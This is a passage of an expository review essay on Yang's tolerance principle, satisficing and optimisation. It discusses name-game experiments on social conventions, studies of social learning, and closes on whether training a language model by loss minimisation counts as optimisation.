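This answers the claim that the principle excludes all minority rules, but it also makes the principle harder to test. A researcher who can choose how to divide the words can often find a group in which the rule has few enough exceptions. Belth and colleagues (2021) reduce this freedom in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* by using a computer program to divide the words. According to Yang, the program considers one feature at a time and, if several divisions produce acceptable rules, chooses the one with the fewest exceptions. That last step is a small optimising step in a search that otherwise stops at what is good enough. Yang also complains that Enger never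 calculated the limit on exceptions for any of his examples. The Norwegian case will remain unresolved until someone does so with a realistic estimate of what children knew at the time.

In *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity*, Goldberg (2018) criticises the companion to the tolerance principle, which covers words that a child has never heard follow or break a rule. Yang counts these words as exceptions, as Shi and Emond did with sentences that the babies never heard in swapped form. If a rule could apply to 100 words, a child must hear roughly 78 of them follow it before she extends it, even if she never meets a real exception. For the prefix "pre-", which can go before almost any noun that suggests the start of something, Goldberg estimates that someone who knows 1,000 suitable nouns would need to have heard about 855 of them with the prefix. Goldberg adds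 that a learner who has to remember all these cases to count them gains little efficiency from the rule.

The first number looks less extreme if children settle their rules early. With only 20 suitable words, a child would need to hear 14 of them. The point about memory is not decisive, because Yang's calculation concerns the time a speaker takes to find a word, and she could save time later even if she had to store many examples first. But it does show how much his argument depends on leaving out the burden on memory. He leaves it out because, he says, too little is known about how demanding it is to store a word or a rule.

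Kapatsinski, also a linguist, disputes the derivation's starting assumption, that people search memory word by word. He argues that the brain processes many things in parallel, that psycholinguists have never accepted such a search, and that without it there is no reason to expect the limit to be N / ln N. Yang replies that a parallel brain can still produce serial behaviour, as when someone recites the digits of π. He also cites the time people took to recognise 97 irregular past-tense forms, which correlated more strongly with a word's frequency rank (0.67) than with the logarithm of its frequency (0.64). The difference is small, and Yang himself calls the direct evidence for word-by-word search tentative.

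If Kapatsinski is right, the formula could still predict when people adopt a rule, but it would need a different explanation. Yang allows that the formula may prove to be "a lucky guess". He also thinks it may apply outside language, for instance to someone who finds that seven of ten new species on an island eat plants and must decide whether to assume the next one does too. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) has since tested it on a small language model, and Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang have tested it on people learning social conventions.

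## Experiments on how groups settle on conventions

A convention is an arbitrary behaviour that works because others do it too, such as driving on the left. Someone learning a convention has to find out what the others do, and while it is forming, the others are learning too. Researchers have studied this with a game in which strangers try to give the same name to a face. Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang used records of that game to argue that people commit to a name at a threshold derived from the tolerance principle.

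### The name game

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited players online and paired them at random in each round. Both players saw the same face, which never changed between rounds, and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. If the names matched, each player gained 50 cents. If not, each lost 25 cents, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. The players then saw what their partner had typed and moved to a new partner. They did not know who their partners were or how many people were in the game, and they earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

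In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name spread to more than 60 per cent of players by round 12 and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 and 96 also agreed on a single name. No name was an obvious choice at the start, since the number of distinct names players typed was greater than the number of people in the game.

In other groups, a network limited each player to the same four partners. When those four were the player's nearest neighbours on a ring, partners agreed sooner, in some cases half the time by round 4. But after about 25 rounds, no name was used by more than 45 per cent of the players, because small clusters had settled on different names.

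Centola and Baronchelli explained the results with a model in which each player keeps a list of names and picks one at random. If it matches the name her partner picked, she deletes all the others, and if it doesn't, she adds her partner's pick to her list. They found that 95 per cent of players' choices were consistent with this model. However, this test is easy to pass in the early rounds, when a player might have six names on her list and any of them would count as consistent.

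### Overturning an established name

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the same game to find out how many dissenters it takes to replace a convention. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30, with 10 cents at stake in each round. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates of the researchers all began typing a different one and never switched.

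In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the players, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other players adopted the new name. In one of the five pairs of groups, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

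Centola and colleagues modelled their players as simple optimisers. Each player remembers the last M names that partners used and picks the most frequent, which is her best response if the next partner resembles the previous ones. With M between 9 and 13, the model predicted 80 per cent of choices. Many of these choices were easy to predict, because in half the groups nearly everyone kept using the established name.

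In simulations of large populations where people remembered their last 12 encounters (M = 12), Centola and colleagues found that a minority of 24.2 per cent was enough to change the convention. This tipping point rises to 40 per cent if people remember 100 encounters, and falls below 10 per cent if they like the new name twice as much as the old one, so Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal figure. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes a later experiment by Andreoni and colleagues with 54 groups of 20 people, in which groups almost never changed their convention when the incentives put the tipping point above 35 per cent.

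### Four models of the same players

Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang (2026), in *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions*, went back to the 2015 games in which anyone could meet anyone, with 264 people in six groups. According to *How People Learn Social Norms*, an unsigned summary of the study, they reconstructed what each player had seen by each round and compared her next choice with four models:

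- Imitation: she repeats the most recent name that produced a match.
- Best response: she picks the most frequent name in her memory.
- Proportional choice: she picks each name as often as it appears in her memory, which is probability matching.
- Threshold: she chooses in proportion until one name is frequent enough to pass the tolerance principle, then picks that name every time.

If a player remembers 12 encounters, the tolerance principle's limit on exceptions is 12 / ln 12, or 4.83. She can therefore tolerate at most four exceptions, so she adopts a name once it appears in 8 of the 12 encounters.

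Suppose she remembers "Mary" five times, "Anna" four times and "Sophie" three times. A best-response learner always picks "Mary". A threshold learner picks "Mary" 42 per cent of the time, "Anna" 33 per cent and "Sophie" 25 per cent. If seven of the twelve remembered names are "Mary", the threshold learner picks it 58 per cent of the time. With eight or more, it always picks "Mary", so the two models make the same prediction.

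*How People Learn Social Norms* reports that once players' memories were full, the threshold model correctly predicted 87.9 per cent of their choices, imitation 81.1 per cent and best response 75.2 per cent. Before any name had caught on, best response predicted only about 31 per cent. Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site, gives rounder figures of nearly nine in ten for the threshold model, eight in ten for imitation and six in ten for best response, but does not specify which rounds they cover. Including the early rounds could explain the lower figure for best response, but it should also have lowered the threshold model's figure.

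### What the accuracy figures can show

A high score is easy to get in the later rounds. Memories fill after 12 encounters, and by then most players were already using the name that would win. If that name's share rose steadily from 60 per cent in round 12 to 100 per cent in round 21, someone who knew the winner in advance and predicted it for every player from round 13 to round 30 would have been right about nine times in ten. The threshold model did not have this information, but 87.9 per cent is still less impressive than it sounds, and the gaps between the models matter more.

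The gaps depend on how the researchers scored a model that gives only probabilities. If the player who remembers five Marys, four Annas and three Sophies behaves exactly as the threshold model describes, an observer who always guesses "Mary" will be right 42 per cent of the time. An observer who guesses at random in the same proportions as the player will be right only 35 per cent of the time. In general, guessing the most likely answer never does worse, on average, than guessing in proportion to the probabilities.

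If each model had to name one answer per round from the same memories, best response would therefore score at least as well as the threshold model, even if every player followed the threshold model perfectly. The threshold model's lead of almost 13 points must come from something else. Players may often have passed over the name they remembered most often, perhaps for one that had just worked. Or the scoring may have counted something other than exact hits, such as any choice the model allows. If only exact hits counted, a score of nearly nine in ten over a whole game would be hard to explain, because nobody could guess that well in the early rounds, when dozens of names were in play.

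It would be fairer to score each model by the probability it assigned to the player's actual choice. A best response model without randomness would then fail as soon as one player made one unexpected choice. That would be enough to reject it as a literal description of people, but few economists would defend it as one. They usually assume that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

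### Noisy optimisers

*How People Learn Social Norms* also reports that when the leading name filled 48 per cent of players' memories, they chose it about 61 per cent of the time. If the name had filled exactly 48 per cent of every player's memory, this result would not fit best response, which predicts 100 per cent, proportional choice, which predicts 48 per cent, or the threshold model, whose threshold is above 48 per cent.

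But no name can fill exactly 48 per cent of a 12-place memory, so for memories of that length the figure must be an average. Suppose that 44 players in 100 had the leading name in 8 places and the other 56 had it in 4. The average share would be 48 per cent, and the threshold model would predict that 63 per cent of choices went to that name. The figure is therefore strong evidence against best response without noise, but we can't use it to choose between the threshold model and others without knowing how players' memories varied.

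A noisy best response is the most obvious rival. In a common version, a player picks each name with a probability proportional to this quantity, where s is the name's share of her memory and β measures how sensitive she is to differences:

e^(β × s)

If β is 0, a player chooses at random, and if β is very large, she always picks the leading name. A β of about 5.2 reproduces the 61 per cent if each player has one name at 48 per cent and two others at 26 per cent each. The table gives the percentage chance that a player picks the leading name under each model.

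| Places each name fills in memory | Best response | Proportional choice | Threshold | Noisy best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 and 3 | 100 | 42 | 42 | 48 |
| 7 and 5 | 100 | 58 | 58 | 70 |
| 8 and 4 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 85 |
| 11 and 1 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 99 |

The threshold model and noisy best response differ most clearly between seven and eight places, where the first predicts a jump of 42 points and the second a rise of 15. Plotting how often each player chose the leading name against the number of places it filled could show which is right. Each player would need a separate curve, because averaging over people with different memory lengths would smooth out a jump, as it could have done for the students choosing snacks.

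Mistakes also cost players little in the unsettled rounds. With the 2015 payments, a player with seven Marys and five Annas in memory can expect about 19 cents from always typing "Mary" and about 14 cents from choosing each name in proportion to how often it appears in memory. A player who chooses in proportion may simply care little about 5 cents, rather than learn in a different way.

Noisy best response fits established conventions less well. In a large group with β at 5.2, a minority of about 15 per cent would be enough to overturn one, because players would keep trying the new name after hearing it only a few times. The groups in the 2018 experiment kept their conventions against minorities of up to 21 per cent. A single noise level high enough to fit the unsettled rounds therefore seems to make conventions too fragile. The noise could shrink once a name is established, but the model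 would then be close to the two-stage process that Guilbeault and colleagues propose.

They report that their model also outperformed various other optimising models, including Bayesian inference, in which a player starts with beliefs about how common each name is and revises them after each encounter. How much the Bayesian comparison adds depends on how the player chooses. If she starts with no favourite name, weighs all her encounters equally and wants only to match her next partner, she always picks the most frequent name in her memory, as a best-response player does. To behave differently, she would need unequal starting beliefs, some randomness in her choices, or a belief that the group is changing.

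The group was changing quickly, so old encounters were a poor guide. Suppose that a player's first eight encounters included five Marys, and her last four partners all said "Anna". A model that counts all 12 equally predicts "Mary", but "Anna" is probably the better answer. A researcher who ignored the order would think that an optimiser who noticed the trend was choosing at random, or even badly. Centola and colleagues considered modelling a memory that fades gradually, but decided against it because it would have added parameters. The imitation model, which uses only the latest success, did better than best response once memories were full, which also suggests that recent events carry extra weight.

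Deliberate exploration is a less convincing explanation. Unlike a learner in a bandit problem, a player in the name game sees the name her partner typed, whatever she types, so she learns nothing extra by typing a less common one. If she wanted to win others over to a name she prefers, she would do better to repeat it than to switch between several.

### The tipping point under a threshold

Guilbeault and colleagues also simulated the 2018 experiments with each kind of learner. According to the summary, groups of threshold learners abandoned the convention when the share of dissenters was within the range that Centola and colleagues had found with people, while groups of imitators abandoned it when only 10 per cent dissented.

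Suppose that, in a very large group, 25 per cent of players always say the new name and everyone else starts by saying the old one. A player who remembers 12 encounters will have heard the new name three times on average, but some players will by chance have heard it more often. A best responder switches only when she remembers hearing the new name more often than the old one, so she says it about 3 per cent of the time. A threshold learner starts to use the new name some of the time once she remembers hearing it five times, because only seven of her 12 remembered encounters then support the old name. She says the new name about 7 per cent of the time. Another player hears it each time she does, so it spreads faster among threshold learners.

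By round 45, roughly the length of the experiments, about half of the threshold learners would be using the new name, compared with fewer than a tenth of the best responders. The long-run tipping point is 24.2 per cent for best responders, the same as in Centola and colleagues' simulations. It is between 19 and 20 per cent for threshold learners who recheck their memories every round. With a minority of 21 per cent, threshold learners would also switch eventually, but most would still be using the old name after 45 rounds.

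Both the failures at 21 per cent and the successes at 25 per cent therefore fit the threshold model. They are harder to explain with best response, but it could still produce them, because chance has a large effect in a group of 24 and a shorter memory would lower the tipping point. Ten groups are too few to decide between the models, particularly as none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. A longer experiment with a minority of about 22 per cent would be a better test, because threshold learners should eventually change their convention and best responders should keep it.

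Guilbeault and colleagues changed some of their claims between versions of *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions*. In the first version, they wrote that threshold learners were "often" more accurate than imitators and optimisers in simulations, and that the tolerance principle allowed the researchers to "precisely identify" the threshold people use. In the later version, they strengthened the first claim by dropping "often" and weakened the second by writing that they "effectively estimate" the threshold. They also added an experiment.

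### The mind-reading game

In the new experiment, participants had to predict whether another person would choose red or blue (Levitt, 2026, *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can’t Copy*). The other person's choices followed a pattern, but the researchers mixed in a controlled amount of noise (choices that contradicted the pattern). Guilbeault and colleagues registered their plan before collecting the data. They report that, of the models they tested, the tolerance principle best reproduced the rates at which people learned the patterns.

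This design avoids several of the problems with the name game. There is no crowd converging on a single answer, so a model can't score well just by predicting what everyone is already doing. The researchers, not the other players, decide how much contrary evidence each person sees. They also registered the experiment in advance, which left them less freedom to choose an analysis that favoured their model. By contrast, the name-game records were already several years old when the researchers analysed them.

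The most useful cases give one colour a clear but modest lead. If a participant has seen seven reds and five blues, and each choice is independent of the last, an optimiser should predict red every time. The threshold model predicts that she will choose red 58 per cent of the time, but that she will always choose red after eight reds and four blues. Noisy best response also predicts that people learn less reliably when there is more noise, so that pattern alone doesn't establish a threshold. Establishing one requires that the learning rate drop sharply at the calculated level, and that this level move with the number of examples people see, as the formula requires.

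With 12 encounters, the tolerance principle can't be distinguished from a simple two-thirds majority, because both require 8 matching cases. With 30 encounters, the tolerance principle allows eight exceptions and so requires 22 matching cases, while a two-thirds majority requires 20. With six encounters, the tolerance principle requires three and a two-thirds majority requires four. Guilbeault and colleagues call the tolerance principle a "parameter-free" equation, which is true of N / ln N, but a researcher who applies it to the name game still has to decide how many encounters people remember. They did test a range of memory lengths. The usual figure of 12 comes from Centola and colleagues, who estimated it by finding where best response predicted choices well, so they didn't choose it to favour the tolerance principle.

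It is also less clear what N should count here than in language. Yang's N counts distinct words, but in the name game N is the number of encounters, and in the mind-reading game all the choices come from the same person. One could treat each partner in the name game as a separate item, since a player in a group of 24 meets an average of between nine and ten different people in 12 rounds, but players don't know who their partners are. Yang derived the limit from word-search times, so there is no obvious reason for it to apply to these games. If it does predict when people commit to a name, we would still need to explain why.

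Other work with pairs suggests that more information can slow the formation of a convention. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had 40 pairs of students choose repeatedly between two coloured squares, drawn from seven colours. Both partners scored if they picked the same colour. A pair could solve the problem by settling on a ranking of the colours and always choosing the higher one. Only some pairs knew the scoring rule in advance, and only some could see each other's screens. Pairs with more information took longer to form a ranking, although Mohan and Biro had expected them to be faster.

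An ideal optimiser can ignore information she doesn't need, so such a delay would count against optimisation if it had made people score worse. However, a partner who can see the other's screen can copy the choice, and so has less need for a ranking. The experiment also had only ten pairs in each condition. In a second phase, pairs with one experienced partner settled on a ranking faster, but not on the one that partner had used before. The experienced partner seems to have brought the idea that a ranking would work, and then agreed on a new one with the other person.

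### Whether the threshold is a form of satisficing

*How People Learn Social Norms* does not use Simon's term "satisficing". *Social satisficing* (2024), a conference abstract on an earlier stage of the project, does use it. The abstract argues that satisficing had been of limited use because nobody had a theory of what counts as good enough, and offers the tolerance principle as a precise criterion. Levitt also describes the result as evidence that people satisfice when they learn social rules.

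The player's rule does resemble satisficing. The requirement of 8 places out of 12 works like an aspiration level, and she varies her choices until a name reaches it. She then settles on that name without waiting until she is nearly certain, even though a third of her recent partners may have used others.

However, two names cannot both fill 8 of a learner's 12 memory places, so the first name to reach the threshold is always the most frequent one, which is also the best response. The flat-hunter, by contrast, took a flat that was worse than one she had not seen. The threshold learner differs from the optimiser only before she commits, when she often picks a name that she has seen less often than the leading one. At that stage she is probability matching, which has no aspiration level.

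The threshold doesn't reduce a player's searching in the name game, because she sees one name per round both before and after she commits. It may save her the effort of deciding, but she must still keep enough of a count to notice when a convention is failing. If she stopped counting, a minority could never get her to switch names.

A threshold can also come from optimisation, as in optimal stopping. *Threshold Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* describes people who remember only their current action, and who switch when they receive a signal in favour of the alternative and enough of their neighbours have already adopted it. People with such limited memory can arrive at this threshold rule by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to update their actions. However, the threshold in this model applies to neighbours' current behaviour rather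 than to remembered encounters.

Centola and Baronchelli's older model is in some ways closer to Simon's idea of satisficing. A player drops every other name as soon as one works, without comparing how common the names are, so a single match is good enough. The imitation model in the 2026 study is similar, since it repeats the last successful name. It came second, ahead of best response, and this could also count as evidence for satisficing, even though Guilbeault and colleagues treat imitation as a rival to their own account.

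Changing the payments would help separate these possibilities. If a mismatch cost 5 dollars instead of 25 cents, a player with a noisy best response should pick the leading name more consistently. A satisficer who wanted to earn a certain amount might try more names after a costly failure. Under the tolerance principle, the threshold should stay at 8 places out of 12, since the formula depends only on the number of encounters.

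## Experiments on how people use what others do

In the name game, a name was worth typing only because other players typed it. But some restaurants, jobs and medicines are better than others regardless of how many people choose them, and another person's choice is evidence of which ones are better. A learner who satisfices might look at what others do only when her own results disappoint her. An optimising learner would use everything she sees and weight each piece of evidence by its reliability.

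### Copying when dissatisfied

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) looked for copying rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds behind each action, even if she knows almost nothing about her options. In his model, everyone in a population repeatedly chooses an action, gets a payoff that depends partly on luck, and sees one other person's action and payoff. Nobody remembers earlier rounds.

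Copying anyone who did better can lead a population towards the worse action. Suppose a safe action always yields 30, while a risky one yields 100 four times in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 40. When users of the two actions meet, the safe user sees a better payoff 40 per cent of the time and switches to the risky action. The risky user sees a better payoff 60 per cent of the time and switches to the safe action, so the population drifts towards the safe action even though its average payoff is lower.

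Schlag proved that a safe rule must make the difference between these two switching rates proportional to the difference in payoffs. Two such rules do equally well on average. If x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's, the first rule is to copy someone who did better with probability (y − x)/100. The second, copying when dissatisfied, is to copy with probability (100 − x)/100 whatever the other person's payoff. In the example, the first rule moves 28 per cent of people using the safe action to the risky one, and 18 per cent of those using the risky one to the safe one. The second moves 70 and 60 per cent. Both produce a net flow of ten percentage points towards the better action, but Schlag preferred the first because it involves less switching.

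The second rule is a form of satisficing in which the aspiration level varies at random. If a person draws a new level between 0 and 100 each round, with every value equally likely, and copies whenever her payoff falls short, she copies with exactly the probability the rule requires. In a very large population whose members follow this rule and meet at random, almost everyone eventually uses the best action that anyone started with. A fixed level could lead them to a worse action. At a level of 20, for example, people would never leave the safe action but would keep leaving the risky one.

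The proof shows that dissatisfied copying can work for a group, but it doesn't show that people copy this way. It also assumes that people know the highest and lowest possible payoffs.

### Weighing other people's rewards

Testing the optimising hypothesis requires a task in which other people's results are useful but not fully reliable. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, designed one based on differences in taste. Participants played scientists collecting salt from an alien ocean, shown as a grid of 121 tiles. Each had 14 clicks per round to collect as much salt as possible. Neighbouring tiles held similar amounts, and clicking a tile again gave a similar amount to before.

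Participants worked in groups of four, and each collected a different salt. The four maps had a correlation of about 0.6, so rich areas tended to overlap, but the best tile for one person was usually not the best for another. Everyone could see where the others had clicked and what they had found. Copying a partner's best tile would usually give a good result, but searching near it might give a better one.

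Witt and colleagues compared four models. In all of them, a learner estimates the reward of every tile from those she has tried, adds a bonus for tiles she is unsure about, and usually picks a tile with a high total. They differ in how she uses her partners' clicks:

- Asocial learning: she ignores them.
- Decision biasing: she is more likely to pick a tile if more partners have just picked it, whatever they found.
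- Value shaping: she raises her estimate for a tile if a partner found more there than she expected, and lowers it if the partner found less.
- Social generalisation: she treats a partner's reward as a less reliable version of her own, and uses it to revise her estimates for nearby tiles as well.

For a single observation of a tile, the last model works like this, where v is the learner's uncertainty about the tile and n is the noise she attributes to the observation (both are variances):

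new estimate = old estimate + v/(v + n) × (observed reward − old estimate)

For her own clicks, n is close to zero, so she accepts what she sees almost completely. For a partner's clicks, n also includes "social noise", so she moves only part of the way towards what she sees.

Simulated learners first competed in groups of four. The best scorer in each group passed on its model, with occasional random changes, to the next generation. Whatever the starting mixture of models, social generalisation had taken over after 500 generations. It was the best of the four models, but an ideal learner could do better. She would know that if a partner's map differs from hers at one tile, it probably differs in the same direction at the next, whereas the model treats each difference as separate noise.

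Social generalisation also described people best. In the first experiment, with 128 participants, the probability that it was the most common of the four models was 98 per cent. In a second experiment, 132 people alternated between group rounds and solo rounds, in which they could not see their partners' clicks. The probability for social generalisation was 94 per cent in group rounds, while asocial learning was almost certainly the most common model in solo rounds. When a partner found a lot of salt, participants became more likely to click on the same tile, and their clicks on adjacent tiles increased even more. Only social generalisation predicted the effect on adjacent tiles.

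These percentages measure confidence about which model is most common, not the share of people who followed it. Judging by the group size in the researchers' tests, social generalisation best described 57 of the 128 people in the first experiment, fewer than half.

People also gave their partners' results too little weight. The winning simulated learners ended with social noise of about 3.3, while the participants the model described best averaged 12.6. At the start of a round, when v is 1, a partner's reward should therefore have moved a participant's estimate 23 per cent of the way towards that reward, but it moved it only 7 per cent. Participants who relied more on their partners earned more.

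Witt and colleagues suggest that this may be a sensible way to save effort. People might rely on their own results and turn to others only when their own search finds nothing promising. That is close to copying when dissatisfied, which was not among the four models. The experiment is good evidence that people don't follow Schlag's second rule, which requires them to copy without regard to what their partners found. But it can't rule out a mixed strategy, in which a person ignores her partners' rewards until she is dissatisfied and then weighs them carefully. A researcher could test this by checking whether the weight participants give to their partners' rewards drops sharply when their own best reward passes some level.

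*Flexibly biased learning rates in social learning* (Witt, Palminteri and Wu, 2025) tested whether people adjust the weights they give good and bad results to suit the situation. In one task, 97 people chose between two mining sites by trying them; in the other, they read another miner's reviews. It helps to give extra weight to whichever kind of result is rarer. Among people who weighted the two unequally, those learning alone gave good results more weight in both settings, while those learning from reviews did so only where good results were rare. This was closer to the optimum, though they still didn't give bad results extra weight where that would have helped. Everyone did the solo task first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

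### Majorities in a different position

Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, tested whether people can work out that they should sometimes do the opposite of the majority. Students at an Indian university chose between two symbols in a game with two versions, and the better symbol was different in each version. In every session, six demonstrators learned by trial and error. About 68 per cent of demonstrators picked the better symbol on their last try.

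The other 236 students saw only how many demonstrators had picked each symbol, and a message saying whether the demonstrators were playing the same version or a different one. They also knew whether such messages were right one, five or nine times in ten. A "same" message that is right once in ten is as informative as a "different" message that is right nine times in ten, and in both cases an optimiser should pick the symbol that the minority picked.

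On average, the students favoured the right response in all four informative cases, but they did best in the simplest one, when they received a reliable message that the demonstrators were playing the same version. They also tended to follow the majority after a "same" message that was right half the time and so gave no information.

The students responded much more weakly than an optimiser would. After a "same" message that was usually wrong, their odds of choosing a symbol fell by a factor of just over four as the number of demonstrators who chose it rose from none to all six. For a student with no other preference, the probability would fall from about two in three to one in three, whereas an optimiser would go from always choosing the symbol to never choosing it. This could mean that most students gave the evidence some weight, or that some worked out the answer and the rest guessed.

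### Chains of people who each know little

A group can come close to the Bayesian answer even if nobody in it does the calculation. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, describe a rule they call social sampling, for generations of people who learn from the one before:

1. Pick a random member of the previous generation and note what she believes.
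2. Compare her belief with your own new evidence, and accept it with a probability proportional to how likely that evidence would be if she were right.
3. If you reject it, pick someone else and repeat.

Suppose that 60 per cent of one generation believe a gem is of a certain type. A laboratory test comes out positive 60 per cent of the time if they are right and 30 per cent if they are wrong, and everyone in the next generation sees one positive result. They accept a "yes" twice as readily as a "no", so the share who end up believing "yes" is:

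(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.75

Bayes' rule also gives 75 per cent for someone who starts out 60 per cent sure. Each person in the chain believes only "yes" or "no", so the 75 per cent appears only in the share of people who believe "yes". If everyone had picked the likelier answer, the whole generation would have said "yes", and the next generation could not have distinguished a 75 per cent chance from a 99 per cent chance. In this model, the group gets the optimal answer because its members do not optimise individually. Their search also resembles satisficing, since each person takes the first belief that passes a test, though the test's standard varies at random, as in Schlag's second rule.

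Hardy and colleagues tested the rule on 600 people in three chains, each with ten generations of 20. Participants classified gems after seeing four new test results and the answers of a random member of the previous generation, and could ask to see someone else's answers. They asked in only 19 per cent of trials. The share of people who chose a classification correlated at 0.88 with the latest evidence and at 0.60 with all the evidence so far. Knowledge built up over the generations, but people relied mainly on what they had just seen.

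The researchers scored each model by its mean squared error in predicting how many people would choose each classification. The error was about 0.018 for the two versions of social sampling, 0.021 for a model in which people match probabilities without looking at anyone else, 0.126 for simple copying, and 0.122 for a model in which people always pick the likelier answer. This last, optimising model was at a disadvantage because everyone in a generation saw the same test results, so optimisers without noise should all have given the same answer. Most of the advantage of social sampling came from allowing for varied answers, and only a little from including the influence of other people's choices.

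In a second experiment, 1,000 people designed spaceships after seeing one earlier design and which of its parts had failed. Social sampling predicted their choices best in four of five conditions. In the fifth, where failures were the most informative, simple copying predicted best, with an error of 0.037 compared with 0.119 for social sampling. Hardy and colleagues suggest that people may use social sampling mainly when evidence is weak. Another possible reason is that the social sampling model predicts near-unanimity when evidence is strong, so a few careless answers add a lot to its error.

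Groups can also benefit when their members look at very few people. *Ecological Rationality of Social Learning* (Barkoczi, 2016) simulated learners who copied the majority in a small or a large sample of others. Small samples did much better when fewer than half the population had the better option at the start, and only slightly worse otherwise. If 30 per cent have it, they are the majority in 22 per cent of random samples of three but only 10 per cent of samples of nine, so small samples give a good but rare option more chances to spread. An individual who stops looking early may therefore help the group, even if she would have learned more about what most people do from a larger sample.

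### Partners and strangers

People also have to decide how far what they learn from one person applies to the next. In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, speakers repeatedly described abstract figures to a partner. Over six rounds, a long description typically shrinks to a word or two. For example, a figure first described as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand ends up as "martini". When a new partner arrived, the speakers went back to long descriptions. In a 2010 study by Fay and colleagues, people in groups of eight communicated by drawing. They started afresh with their first few new partners, but later began to reuse drawings that had worked before. The study had only four groups.

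Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, in *From Partners to Populations*, explain both findings with a Bayesian model that has two levels. A speaker has beliefs about what words mean to her current partner, φ, and about what they mean in the community, Θ. After seeing how the partner responds, D, she revises both:

P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first term on the right is how well a set of meanings explains the partner's responses, the second is how typical those meanings would be of the community, and the third is what she already believed about the community. Six successes with one partner are strong evidence about that partner but weak evidence about strangers, since they may all be due to a private joke. One success with each of six partners is much stronger evidence about the community. In simulations, the model reproduced both the shortening with one partner and the gradual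 transfer to new ones.

This model could also explain why the experienced partners in Mohan and Biro's colour experiment seemed to keep the idea of a ranking but not the ranking itself, since a general belief can persist after a change of partner even when a more specific one does not.

Guilbeault and colleagues applied the tolerance principle by counting encounters, regardless of who the partner was. The name game could not test this, because its players were anonymous. If players knew their partners, a researcher could arrange for eight of a player's last 12 encounters to support one name, and vary whether those eight were with eight different people or with only two. A threshold based on encounters predicts that players will commit equally readily in both cases, while the two-level model predicts that they will be more confident with strangers when the support came from eight people.

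### People or tasks

The threshold model did best in the name game and graded weighting did best in the search for salt, but no experiment has tested both models on both tasks. Witt and colleagues did not include a threshold model. Guilbeault and colleagues included Bayesian learners, but their game gave players no reason to think one partner more reliable than another. The results could therefore reflect the researchers' choice of models as well as how people learn.

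The tasks also reward different behaviour, so the same optimiser would change abruptly in one and gradually in the other. In the name game, a best-response player switches completely as soon as another name becomes the most common in her memory. In the search for salt, a partner's reward is a quantity, so it makes sense to move an estimate part of the way towards it.

There is good evidence that how people learn depends on the task. When Witt and colleagues repeated their first experiment with the same instructions but cut the correlation between maps to 0.1, asocial learning became the best description of the 156 new participants. In *Social Learning Strategies*, a review of research on people and other animals, Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2020) conclude that one individual may use several strategies, and that these need not match the pattern in the population as a whole.

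But needing to coordinate does not seem to be enough to make people learn differently. Bellamy and colleagues gave half their students a game in which each person's payoff depended only on her own choice, and the other half a game in which partners earned more by choosing the same symbol. The two halves responded to the demonstrators in much the same way. However, these students made a single choice in each round and got no feedback, so they could not settle on a convention gradually, as players of the name game did.

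Whether a threshold is a good rule can also depend on the quality of the evidence. *Threshold Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* models people who switch between two actions only when they have both a signal favouring the switch and enough support from others. If the signals are right 70 per cent of the time and everyone can see everyone else, the whole population learns the better action when the threshold is between 30 and 70 per cent. Below that range people keep switching back and forth, and above it they stay with their first choice. A threshold of two-thirds would therefore work, but if the signals were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would keep people at their first choice. People who weigh evidence by its reliability should lower their threshold when the signals are less reliable, whereas the tolerance principle gives them no reason to.

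## The arguments over whether machine learning is optimisation

Guilbeault takes the threshold that he and his colleagues found in people as evidence of a basic difference between people, who satisfice, and language models, which optimise. Few researchers deny that developers use optimisation to make language models. The dispute is over whether training as a whole counts as optimisation, given its purpose and stopping point, and whether a system produced by optimisation is itself an optimiser.

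### Training as loss minimisation

Suppose developers have m training examples, each with an input x and a correct output y. A network with parameters θ turns x into a prediction f(x; θ), and L measures how wrong that prediction is. The training loss is the average over all the examples:

J(θ) = (1/m) × Σ L(f(x; θ), y)

For a language model, x is a passage of text and y is the next word. L is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Guilbeault uses the example of a sentence about grabbing the leash to walk the dog, with "dog" left out. The loss on this example is 0.69 if the model gives "dog" a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.11 if it gives 90 per cent. Gradient descent lowers the average of these losses step by step.

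Training has the parts of an optimisation problem: options (the possible parameter settings), an objective that scores each one, and a search for better scores. In *Training as optimization*, a University of Oslo lecture, Kutuzov (2023) defines the goal of training as finding the optimal parameter values. Textbooks commonly list an optimisation algorithm among the parts of a learning system, along with the data, the model and the loss function. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) include a chapter called *Optimization for Training Deep Models* in their standard textbook, *Deep Learning*. They call neural network training the most difficult optimisation problem in deep learning, and say that people often spend days to months on hundreds of machines to solve it once.

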